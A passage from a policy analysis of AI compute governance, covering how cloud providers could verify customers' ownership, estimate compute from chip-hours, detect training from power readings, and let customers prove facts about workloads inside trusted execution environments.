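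The listing left the kind of gap that the Affiliates Rule is meant to close. The listing named only companies in Southeast Asia, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, but Megaspeed's 2024 accounts also show wholly owned subsidiaries in Australia and the United States. If the rule takes effect, it will cover the Australian subsidiary but not the American one.

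Intermediaries can hide a buyer even when each company in the chain has genuine owners. Server makers sometimes sell machines containing NVIDIA chips to intermediaries, which resell them to data centers. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that NVIDIA asked two of these makers, Dell and Super Micro, to audit their customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that those customers still had the servers. Singapore opened a separate fraud investigation into server sales after an anonymous tip. A compute provider has an advantage over these sellers because its chips stay in its own building. But if it rents them to a reseller, it may know no more about the final user than a server maker does.

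Contracts can help a provider verify who the buyer is. A provider can require a reseller to name every client that rents more than a certain number of chips, and Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate these clients where relevant. The provider can also ask a subsidiary's parent company to sign the contract, or ask whoever finances a newly founded company to guarantee the payments. If a company profits from the cluster but refuses to sign anything, the provider has a reason to investigate further. These measures still depend on some honesty, because a reseller can hide a client by leaving it off the list.

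### Five ways to carry out the checks

A provider can examine the applicant's documents itself, consult registries and databases, hire an outside verifier, rely on a government's prior approval, or accept a cryptographic credential. The ratings in the table are estimates based on how each method works.

| Method | Reliability | Cost and speed | Personal data the provider collects |
|---|---|---|---|
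| Documents checked by the provider | Catches crude forgeries, weak against shell companies | Staff time; days or weeks for a complex group | Most, including copies of identity papers |
| Registries and databases | Good for facts that the registry itself confirms | Cheap; minutes to days | Names and whatever else the registry publishes |
| Outside identity verifier | Depends on the verifier's skill and independence | A fee for each customer; usually days | Little, if the verifier reports only its conclusion |
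| Government pre-approval | Potentially the highest, because officials can use intelligence | Expensive for the government; weeks or months | Little, but the government collects a great deal |
| Cryptographic credential | No better than the issuer's investigation | Expensive to set up, then seconds per use | Least |

An outside verifier can spread the cost of a difficult investigation over several providers. The Dutch applicant would send its directors' passports to one specialist firm, and every provider it approached would receive the same report. But a mistake by the verifier would affect all of them, and a thief who broke into its records would get every applicant's documents. If applicants pay the verifier, it also has a commercial reason not to be too strict.

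Governments can approve customers or data centers in advance. The United States did this for foreign data centers through the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, but Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule abolished it. The same rule keeps a form of pre-approval for the United Arab Emirates, where exporters need no license under the new country requirement if every party to the transaction is on an approved list.

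BIS's rules for chip designers suggest what approval might involve. A designer could qualify temporarily as "authorized" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries and had no ultimate parent in a restricted country. From April 13, 2026, it also had to have applied for permanent approval within the past 180 days, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. A designer would lose its temporary status if officials took more than 180 days to decide on its application. Holland & Knight warns that designers headquartered in some other countries, including Israel, face immediate disruption if BIS has not already approved them. A similar scheme for compute customers could leave a legitimate company waiting months to rent chips.

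A 5,000-chip order is large enough to justify combining methods. The provider could search registries and government lists on the first day, then pay a specialist to trace the foreign holding company while the two sides negotiate. An applicant for eight chips would probably go elsewhere if it had to wait that long.

### Proving where the parent is without naming the shareholders

The Dutch applicant's investors may have good reasons to keep their names private. A cryptographic credential could let a company prove that its ultimate parent is outside the restricted countries without showing the provider its share register. It would work like this for an eligible company:

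1. The company gives its full ownership records to a trusted issuer, which traces the ultimate parent and finds out where it is headquartered.
2. The issuer creates a digital certificate containing the company's registration number, the parent's country, an expiry date and a public key that belongs to the company. It signs the certificate, so any later change would invalidate the signature.
3. When the company applies for chips, the provider sends it the current list of restricted countries and a single-use nonce.
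4. The company's software computes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The statement here is that the company holds a valid certificate from this issuer and that the country in it is not on the list.
5. The provider checks the proof against the issuer's public key and the nonce, and confirms that the issuer has not revoked the certificate. It learns the company's registration number but not the parent's country or the shareholders' names.

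For the fourth step, the software gives each country a number, subtracts each number on the restricted list from the number for the parent's country, and multiplies the results. If the parent's country is on the list, one difference is zero, so the product is zero. Otherwise the product is not zero, and the company can prove this by showing that it knows a number that gives 1 when multiplied by the product, since no such number exists for zero.

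If a parent company has country number 7 and the restricted list contains 3 and 5, the product is (7 − 3) × (7 − 5) = 8. Cryptographic software does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, here 13. Multiplying 8 by 5 gives 40, which leaves a remainder of 1, so the company can complete the proof with the number 5. A parent with country number 5 would get (5 − 3) × (5 − 5) = 0 and could not complete the proof, because any number times 0 is 0. The proof hides the country number 7, the product 8 and the multiplier 5 from the provider. Real systems use far larger primes, and the current restricted list would have 23 entries, for the 22 embargoed countries and Macau.

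A zero-knowledge proof lets the company use one certificate with any government's list of restricted countries. It would be simpler for the issuer to sign a dated statement that the company's parent is outside those countries, but the company would then need a new statement whenever a government changed its list, and a separate one for each country with its own list.

The issuer could be a company registry, an auditor, a bank that already knows the owners, or a government agency. An auditor that prepares a group's consolidated accounts would find the work easiest, since it has to know which companies belong to the group. The issuer would need to be liable for careless mistakes, because the cryptography cannot correct them. If an issuer had accepted Megaspeed's Singaporean owner without further checks, the company would have received a valid certificate.

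Companies can already use a digital credential called the vLEI to prove which legal entity they are, and employees can use one to prove their role at a company. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of 20-character company codes, introduced the vLEI in 2022 as a verifiable version of those codes. The vLEI does not certify where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered. The public records behind the codes include parent companies, based on consolidated accounts, but not every company has a code, and companies can give reasons for not reporting a parent. A credential for compute customers could build on this system, but someone would still have to investigate the owners.

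A credential that proves only the ultimate parent's country would not satisfy the November 2026 rule, because the rule's customer check covers ownership or control at any level. An issuer could add a second field confirming that no owner or controller is in a restricted country. This would be easy to confirm for a firm with three founders but hard for a group with thousands of shareholders, some of whom may live in China. The credential also does not show that the company holding it is the one using the chips. Showing that would require tying the credential to the attestation of a particular session.

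Cryptography could also help providers notice a buyer that spreads its orders among them. Heim and Egan recommend private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. In one common version, each provider scrambles its customers' registration numbers with a secret key, and the other scrambles the results again with its own. The order of the two keys does not matter, so a customer of both providers has the same code on both lists. A buyer that used a different shell company for each order would not produce a match. To detect such a buyer, providers could compare the registration numbers of their customers' ultimate parent companies, if they had traced those parents correctly.

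### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The US government's 2024 budget gave FinCEN $229 million and 350 staff to supervise them. These sums pay for checks on millions of people and for monitoring their transactions, so they are a poor guide to the cost of examining a few hundred large compute customers.

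A provider can afford a thorough check on a single large order. The Dutch company's contract comes to 87.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the provider would receive about $175 million, and a $50,000 investigation of the owners would cost less than 0.03 percent of that. The same investigation would take a much larger share of the revenue from a smaller order, which is one reason to set a minimum size for the full procedure.

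Much of the work banks do to detect suspicious activity goes to false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, roughly one for every 25 alerts. Some reports probably covered several alerts, and the institute was arguing for lighter rules, but the ratio still suggests that most alerts did not lead to a report.

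Compute providers would face the same difficulty if few of their applicants had anything to hide. Suppose 1,000 honest companies and 10 fronts for restricted buyers apply for large clusters, and a check flags 5 percent of the honest companies and 80 percent of the fronts. The provider would have to investigate 58 applicants, 50 of them honest, and would still miss two fronts. Unlike a bank with millions of alerts, it could investigate every case by hand, but this might delay each of the 50 honest companies by weeks.

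Missed cases are harder to count, so Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers for *Global Shell Games* (2012). They emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries, and asked for help forming one. International standards required such firms to identify their clients, but in 48 percent of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it did not ask for any identity documents. Many countries have tightened their rules since then, so the figures may be too high for today. They still suggest that a provider should not assume somebody else has checked the owners of a foreign shell company.

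A compute provider can carry out these identity checks without seeing what the customer runs. The checks use company records, ownership charts, government lists, payment details, contracts and login addresses, all of which stay outside the TEE. Egan and Heim concluded that their scheme would not require access to customers' code or data. Even if the Dutch applicant insisted on confidential computing, the provider could still trace the company to Shenzhen.

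## Measuring compute use without reading the workload

Once a provider knows who its customer is, it can use its own invoices to work out how much compute the customer uses. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal relies on this, because providers would apply the full know-your-customer procedure only to customers whose total computation reached a threshold.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

The threshold would be a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the number used to train the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. That model cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would initially have covered only a handful of models, from companies that could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might lower the threshold if better algorithms produced the same results with less compute, or raise it if society became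 better at managing the risks.

For each customer above the threshold, a provider would verify the company and its owners, ask for a general description of the project, and record its decision to supply or refuse the compute. It would then watch for changes, such as an order larger than the project needs or signs of training from a customer that said it would only run finished models.

Providers would also have to report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Besides sanctions lists and ownership ties, the profile could include logins from a country of concern and large data transfers to or from it. Providers can still see both the logins and the transfers when a workload runs in a TEE.

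A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim worried that this unit would know far less about the industry than the companies it supervised, so they suggested rewards for whistleblowers and, if necessary, government spot checks. They also wanted export rules to require companies on the Entity List to get a license for compute above the threshold. The November 2026 rule covers many more companies, and it measures the speed of the chips instead of the work they do.

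Egan and Heim claimed that the scheme needs no access to code or data, because providers charge for chips by the hour and can convert the hours into operations. Providers would set warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either far less compute than a leading developer or about as much.

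### From chip-hours to operations

The conversion is a single multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

The peak is the chip's maximum speed. An H100's TPP of 15,832 corresponds to 989.5 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Utilization is the share of that peak the customer's program achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

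Suppose a customer rents 760 H100s, just enough to exceed the TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule, and uses them for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

760 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. The customer with 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform that many. Doing it in 90 days at the same utilization would take about 32,500 chips.

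The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of the rental, but it has to estimate utilization. The table shows how much the estimate matters.

| Utilization | Operations by 760 H100s in 90 days | H100s needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 65,000 |
| 30% | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 43,300 |
| 40% | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 32,500 |
| 50% | 2.9 × 10²⁴ | 26,000 |
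| 60% | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 21,700 |

An estimate of compute use that assumes 60 percent utilization is three times as high as one that assumes 20 percent. The customer can measure its own utilization, but a customer close to the threshold has a reason to understate it. Number format adds to the uncertainty, because an H100 can perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the provider cannot see which format a program inside a TEE uses.

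In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured NVIDIA's older A100 chips and found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation the chips could have done.

No program can run faster than the chip's peak speed. Even at 100 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, a customer would need about 6,500 H100s to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the customer rents only 5,000 for that period, the provider can use the invoice alone to rule out a training run of this size on its own chips, without seeing what runs inside the trusted execution environment.

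A regulator could avoid most disputes about utilization by setting a standard rate and stating the threshold in chip-hours. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100-hours. The Dutch applicant's contract for 5,000 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s, comes to 87.6 million chip-hours. If the applicant used all the chips continuously, it would reach the 50 percent warning after 292 days, the 80 percent warning after 468 and the threshold after 585. The provider could make this calculation before signing the contract and complete its checks before service begins.

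Assuming the same chip utilization for every customer would be unfair to some, because a company that used its chips inefficiently would reach the threshold with less actual computation than a more efficient competitor. That seems acceptable if crossing the threshold only triggers an identity check, but harder to justify if it triggers a ban.

### What the total leaves out

Egan and Heim designed their threshold for model development, not inference, but a provider can't tell the two apart from an invoice. They suggested that the provider start with the type of cluster and how its chips are connected, which it knows from the order. A customer that wants 10,000 chips with fast connections among all of them may well be planning a large training run, since an inference service can usually divide its requests among many smaller groups of chips.

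A customer's total also doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. Egan and Heim noted that developers test and refine their designs, so a whole project may use two to four times as much compute as the training itself. A customer billed for 10²⁶ operations might therefore have produced a model trained with only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵. The customer's total use could exceed a threshold that the model's training compute does not.

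*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", a way to use compute totals even when some of the work is unknown. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and an inspector checks the entries. The data center then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

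For example, 5,000 H100s running for 90 days provide 10.8 million chip-hours. If the inspector accepts that 9 million of them went to inference, 1.8 million remain. In that time, the chips could have performed at most about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, even at full speed with 8-bit numbers. This limit is only valid if the inspector has a good reason to accept the entry for the 9 million hours. If the customer used a TEE, that reason would have to come from outside measurements or from the customer.

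Providers can also restrict what a cluster can do. Scher and Thiergart think it is especially promising to limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text between users and a finished model, but not the much larger intermediate results that chips exchange when they train a model together.

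A provider could offer such a cluster to customers who say they need only inference. The limit would work with a TEE, because the provider controls the network and does not have to read what passes through it. Scher and Thiergart think providers could probably introduce it with minor changes to existing technology. A customer could still train a model within one group of 128 H100s, but the group could perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.

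### Runs split between providers

Suppose a developer rents 6,500 H100s from each of five providers for 90 days and connects them for one training run. At 40 percent utilization, the 32,500 chips perform 10²⁶ operations. Each provider bills for only a fifth of that, too little to trigger even a warning set at 50 percent of 10²⁶. Splitting the purchase this way is the equivalent of structuring in banking, where a customer breaks a large cash deposit into smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold.

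Splitting a training run across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to combine their results repeatedly. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes newer methods that require this much less often. For example, INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, needed to synchronize only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting a run has become significantly more feasible, though how likely anyone is to try it remains uncertain. According to earlier work that Ansari cites, start-ups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (weights) across continents. The largest models have many times more parameters.

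Ansari also discusses a more general objection from Mueller, a critic who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so a government could control it only by controlling all computer networks. Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. Ansari takes the objection seriously and warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

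Large runs would still cost a lot. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's large model, would cost about $441 million under the limits of one proposed international agreement. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost several billion dollars. The paper proposes that authorities audit organizations they suspect of hiding compute purchases, much as they investigate structured bank deposits. This partly answers Mueller, since investigators can follow large payments without controlling every computer. But they need a reason to suspect someone, and a developer that rents from five providers leaves only part of the evidence with each.

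The providers could pool their counts. In the simplest arrangement, each would report its large customers' chip-hours to a government agency every month, and the agency would add them up. This would expose the five-way split if the developer used its own name, or if the providers had traced its shell companies to the same parent. The agency would also learn how much compute every large AI developer rents and from whom. A sudden rise might show when a company had started training a new model, and that information would be valuable to competitors if it leaked.

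If providers exchanged the figures directly, they would learn the size of one another's accounts, which US antitrust law may forbid. Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on what providers may share. They see an encouraging precedent in the agencies' position that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats would be unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

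Cryptography can reduce what each provider reveals. Suppose three providers know that they have a customer in common, which has used 20 million chip-hours at provider A, 25 million at B and 30 million at C. Each pair of providers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. If the numbers are 50 for A and B, 15 for A and C, and 70 for B and C, the providers publish these figures:

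| Provider | True count (millions) | Calculation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 + 50 + 15 | 85 |
| B | 25 | 25 − 50 + 70 | 45 |
| C | 30 | 30 − 15 − 70 | −55 |
| Total | 75 | | 75 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the published figures add up to the true total of 75 million, which is above the 70 million threshold. None of the published figures shows how much the customer used at a particular provider. A real system would use much larger random numbers. The method does not work with only two providers, because each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. Every participant also learns the customer's total use, unless the providers use a more elaborate version that reveals only whether the total exceeds the threshold.

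A high pooled total would give the providers a reason to ask the customer what it was doing, but it would not prove that anyone had split a training run. A retailer could reach the same total by running its website and recommender systems on three clouds to guard against an outage at one of them. The total would also exclude any chips the customer owned or rented from a company outside the arrangement.

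### Recognizing training from power readings

Training and inference use electricity differently, so a provider may be able to distinguish them without reading anything inside the chip. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this was "likely difficult" if the operator was a government determined to cheat. Several studies published in 2026 obtained good results, mostly under easier conditions.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 to measure their magnetic field, which changes with the current the chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings while the chip either trained or ran one of 17 language models, with between 4 billion and 21 billion parameters, or handled one of 25 non-AI workloads, counting idling as one.

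The software first determines whether the chip is doing AI work, then whether that work is training or inference. It relies mainly on the frequencies in the electrical current and ignores the current's overall strength. It classified 97 percent of the recordings correctly, including recordings of models it had not encountered before.

A chip's power draw can help show whether it is running training or inference, because training involves steps that inference lacks. Both pass data forward through the model to produce an answer. Training then works backward through the model to calculate how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The speed of the update depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits have less to do and the chip briefly draws less power. Gargiulo and Kulp found this dip to be the most recognizable sign of training.

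A provider can also use the chip's sensors. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings every second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the rest of the computer. They collected about 117 GPU-hours of data on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to servers with eight B200s. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly labeled about 3 percent of the other work as training.

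They attribute much of the result to how much computation training requires. The backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the forward one, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as just processing it. The classifier also worked on a type of chip missing from its training data, as long as it had been trained on the other eight. This would help a provider that buys new hardware every year.

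Neither study covered a whole cluster, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated the power use of a data center. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate at once and then all exchange results at once, which makes power rise and fall about once a second. This cycle drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so the researchers adapted a method from sonar that can follow a wandering signal.

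In the simulation, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. It raised a false alarm in 1 percent of the periods without a large training run. An ordinary meter that takes at least two readings a second would be enough. But the method detects a regular cycle and cannot confirm that training caused it, because scheduled batches of inference could produce a similar pattern.

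Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one H200 and used software to flag anything that did not resemble it, rather than teaching the software to recognize training. Over 23.4 hours of recordings, the permitted work was either a small language model reading prompts and generating text or the chip sitting idle. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training.

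This approach suits a customer who has promised to run only one kind of program, such as the Dutch retailer with its recommender system. An outside inspector would need temporary access to the chips to make the recordings, but a provider already owns them. The recordings have to cover everything the customer may do. When Kimpson set the alarm without recordings of an idle chip, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. If the retailer updated its software, that might also cause false alarms until the provider made new recordings. If the retailer used a TEE, the provider would also need evidence that the work it recorded was the recommender system.

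Deliberate disguise lowers detection, by amounts that vary greatly with the method and the disguise.

False alarms would limit how a provider could use any of these methods. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, a provider monitoring 1,000 chips separately would get about 2,700 false alarms a day. Combining the readings from many chips over several hours should reduce that number considerably. Even then, an alarm would justify asking the customer a question but would be weak grounds for closing an account.

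A provider that detects training with these classifiers still does not know what kind of model the customer is training or for whom. It would not learn, for example, that the Polish company has a secret client in Beijing.

### Confidential mode and full clusters

It is an open question whether the power and telemetry results hold for chips in confidential mode. An encrypted chip still draws current, and training a model in a TEE still requires the backward calculation and weight updates, so the signs of training should remain. But encrypting data on its way to and from the chip adds work and delays, which could change the patterns a classifier has learned to recognize.

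A provider could investigate this itself by running training and inference jobs in confidential mode, recording the power they use, and training the classifier on those recordings. It would not need any customer's cooperation, and it would have good reason to do this before relying on published accuracy figures.

Readings from the chip's own sensors are less dependable. Providers usually get them through NVIDIA's management software, which works with the GPU's driver. In a confidential session, the driver runs inside the customer's protected virtual machine, so the provider may have to rely on the customer to pass on the readings, and a dishonest customer could send false ones.

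Rahman and Tajdari considered this problem for operators who control their own software. They concluded that a reliable system would need tamper-proof readings, a signature showing that the readings came from the chip, and protection for the monitoring program. A customer in full control of a TEE presents a similar difficulty. A probe on the power cable avoids it because the customer cannot reach the probe.

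Full clusters are difficult for a different reason, which is that a provider would need 32,500 probes to copy Gargiulo and Kulp's set-up for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Meters for whole racks would be far more practical, but each would mix the signals of many chips. Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed a single A100's power draw by only about 0.4 percent, partly because one chip has no others to exchange results with. Thousands of chips working in step should produce a much larger swing, which gives some grounds for optimism about rack meters.

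However, their evidence for a whole data center comes from a simulation. The researchers based the simulated training on published measurements but designed the inference model themselves, and they have not yet compared it with real recordings. They also assumed that one large job accounted for 90 percent of the power used for AI. A cloud data center may serve dozens of customers at once, so a meter at the building's main supply would measure only their combined power use. The provider knows which racks each customer rents, so it could meter each large customer's racks separately.

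### What the readings reveal about the customer

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because the readings contain no code, data or model weights. They are right about what the readings contain, but someone may be able to infer more from them. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights. In other experiments, attackers reconstructed users' text by finding out which parts of a model had processed it. Confidential computing is supposed to protect all of this information.

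The risk depends on how detailed the readings are. Chip-hours reveal only the scale of the customer's business. A meter that records a rack's power twice a second can show when the customer is busy and perhaps when it is training, but it combines the activity of dozens of chips. A probe that records one chip's current ten million times a second captures far more, and a customer could reasonably see the probe as an attempt to get around the protection they paid for.

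Providers do not need that much detail to recognize training. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second, because most of the useful information lay in slow changes in the readings. A provider could therefore use the slowest meter that is still accurate enough and discard the recording after classifying it. It could also show the customer the result and let them explain it.

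These limits belong in the contract, because the customer cannot enforce them technically. The provider owns the cables and can attach a faster probe without the customer knowing. Even a meter that stays within the limits reveals some business information, such as when an AI lab began training its next model. A hospital that rents chips to examine scans would probably accept this, but an AI lab might not, especially if the provider developed competing models.

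## How a customer can prove facts about a hidden workload

A power meter may show a provider that a customer is training a model, but not what kind of model it is or who ordered it. The customer could show the provider its code and data, but few would accept that. With confidential computing, the customer can instead run an agreed checking program alongside the workload inside the TEE. The program examines the workload, the hardware signs the result, and the provider or regulator receives only that result. The customer can't secretly substitute a more lenient program, because the attestation would then contain a different hash.

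Heim and colleagues call these checks "detailed workload verification". A customer might prove that it left a certain dataset out of training, or that its model got a certain score on a safety test. It might also show that its chips trained several small models instead of one large model subject to stricter rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could request such evidence selectively, as tax authorities audit only some taxpayers, so most customers would not have to produce it.

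Zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a company keep its shareholders private, could in principle also let a customer prove facts about a hidden workload without special hardware. But Bicakci thinks producing such a proof takes too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of weights. The main proposals therefore rely on secure hardware or on repeating part of the work on machines that both sides trust.

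### A retailer proves that it runs only a recommender system

The Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer rents 1,000 H200s from a German provider and claims the exemption for recommender systems. It has to show that the chips ran nothing else. The US rule prescribes no technical procedure for this, but one could work as follows:

1. The retailer and the provider choose an independent auditor. The auditor reads the retailer's source code under a confidentiality agreement, confirms that it only selects and orders goods, and compiles it. The auditor then signs a list of the resulting hashes.
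2. A security firm writes the checking program and publishes its source code. The retailer, the provider and the auditor read the code and approve its hash. The program starts other software only if the auditor's list includes it, and blocks remote logins that could load anything else.
3. The 1,000 chips fill 125 servers of eight. On each server, the checking program starts first inside the TEE and creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the TEE, and the hardware includes a hash of the public key in its attestation report.
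4. The provider verifies the report and confirms that it comes from one of its own servers. Otherwise the retailer could run an honest session elsewhere and pass on those reports. The retailer makes its own check, then sends the keys that decrypt its data.
5. Every hour, the checking program signs a numbered statement that only listed software has run. In a 30-day month, the 125 servers produce 90,000 statements.
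6. The provider compares the statements with its invoices and gives the result to the exporter, which has to report the arrangement to BIS.

| Party | Keys it holds | What it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Keys to its data and models | Everything |
| Auditor | Key that signs the list of approved software | Source code, but no shoppers' data |
| Security firm | None | Nothing from the rented chips |
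| Chip makers | Keys that certify genuine chips | Attestation reports, if the parties use the makers' verification services |
| Provider | None for the workload | Hashes, hourly statements and chip-hours |
| BIS | None | The result in the exporter's report |

Comparing the statements with the invoices matters because the retailer could shut down the approved session at night and start a different one. The provider billed 720,000 chip-hours for the month. If the statements cover only 700,000, the other 20,000 could have supplied at most 1.4 × 10²³ operations, about one seven-hundredth of 10²⁶. That is far too few for a leading language model, but the retailer would still have to explain the gap because the exemption requires it to run recommender systems "exclusively". The cause might be a broken server, which the provider can confirm from its repair records.

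The auditor's list has to cover scripts and settings as well as programs. Much AI software consists of scripts run by a general program such as Python, which has the same hash whether the script ranks shoes or trains a language model. The checking program could also let only lists of product numbers leave the TEE. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, warns that someone could encode the weights of a forbidden model in output that looks harmless.

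The retailer also has reason to worry about how much information leaves the TEE. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but the answers to 30 well-chosen questions can distinguish more than a billion possibilities. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected party confirm beforehand that the tests can reveal very little information. The retailer's contract could therefore specify the questions and how often the provider may ask them.

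The hourly statements identify the software but not its inputs or outputs. Bicakci's design for auditing grant decisions covers those too. It produces a signed record for every application, linking the original document, the cleaned-up version that the model read, the model and scoring rules, and the resulting evaluation. An online shop makes too many recommendations for anyone to examine each one, but it could keep similar records and open a few if the provider questioned a particular hour.

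### Proving that a training run stayed under a limit

Suppose an AI lab wants to prove that it trained a language model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The checking program can estimate the total from the number of weights in the model and the number of tokens it processed. For each token, a typical model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as much computation as simply processing the text, or about six operations per weight and token:

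operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The checking program would report to the provider only that the total was below 10²⁶ operations and how many chip-hours the run used. At 40 percent utilization on H100s, the run would use about 17 million chip-hours. If the provider billed 30 million, the lab would have to account for the other 13 million.

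The lab could try to cheat by stopping a run just below the limit and declaring a "new" run that starts from the saved weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that every run start from weights that a known random-number generator produces from a short seed. The checking program could regenerate these weights and confirm that the run started from scratch. If the lab openly continued training an older model, it would have to add the operations already used to train that model to the new run's total.

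A meter inside the chip would make the count less dependent on the lab's software. Ansari describes one design that spreads up to 10,000 small security circuits across a chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add about half a percent to the H100's 80 billion. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, but engineers designed those for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest protection against someone determined to cheat.

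### Inspecting training after it has finished

Shavit wanted governments to be able to check a training run months later, even if the developer was willing to cheat. In his proposal, the chip's firmware pauses at random moments and copies the part of the model held in the chip's memory. The developer stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash of it. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each copy. On a rented cluster, the customer could store the copies while the hashes stayed on the provider's chips, and the provider could not reconstruct the weights from the hashes.

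The developer also has to keep a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model processed it, the settings, and saved versions of the model. At first, the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript. The developer later loads the real transcript into a "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides have secured and disconnected from outside networks. Programs there check the transcript against the hashes and repeat short stretches of the training. The test has to accept small differences because hardware variations mean the results never match perfectly.

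If the developer faked 100 of 1,000 stretches, a random sample of 20 would include at least one fake about 88 percent of the time, and repeating those 20 would take 2 percent of the original computation. Recognizing a fake is harder. Researchers have deceived earlier methods for doing so, and Shavit leaves finding a reliable one as an open problem. He suggests making the developer log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know what the chips will record. That does not easily extend to reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, because much of the data does not exist until training is under way.

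An inspector can detect a secret run by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a month. If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the 10,000 will have recorded at least one. A chip chosen at random from all 100,000 then has a 9.5 percent chance of holding a copy from the run, and inspecting 24 chips gives a 90 percent chance of detecting it. If the company had a million chips and still used 10,000 secretly, the inspector would need to check about 240 for the same chance.

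Shavit's guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a copy made before the run reached the limit is not evidence of a violation. It also excludes chips without the necessary security features, and companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of those by 2023. Some newer chips would be exempt too, because the firmware cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling.

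### Combining independent checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions:

- Did the declared work take place as described?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the same chips do any undeclared work?
- Are there other chips that the inspector does not know about?

The auditor's list and the hourly statements address the first two questions for the retailer, and the invoices help with the third. The fourth matters little for the retailer's exemption, which concerns what this data center supplies, but its answer could show whether a lab broke a limit on training.

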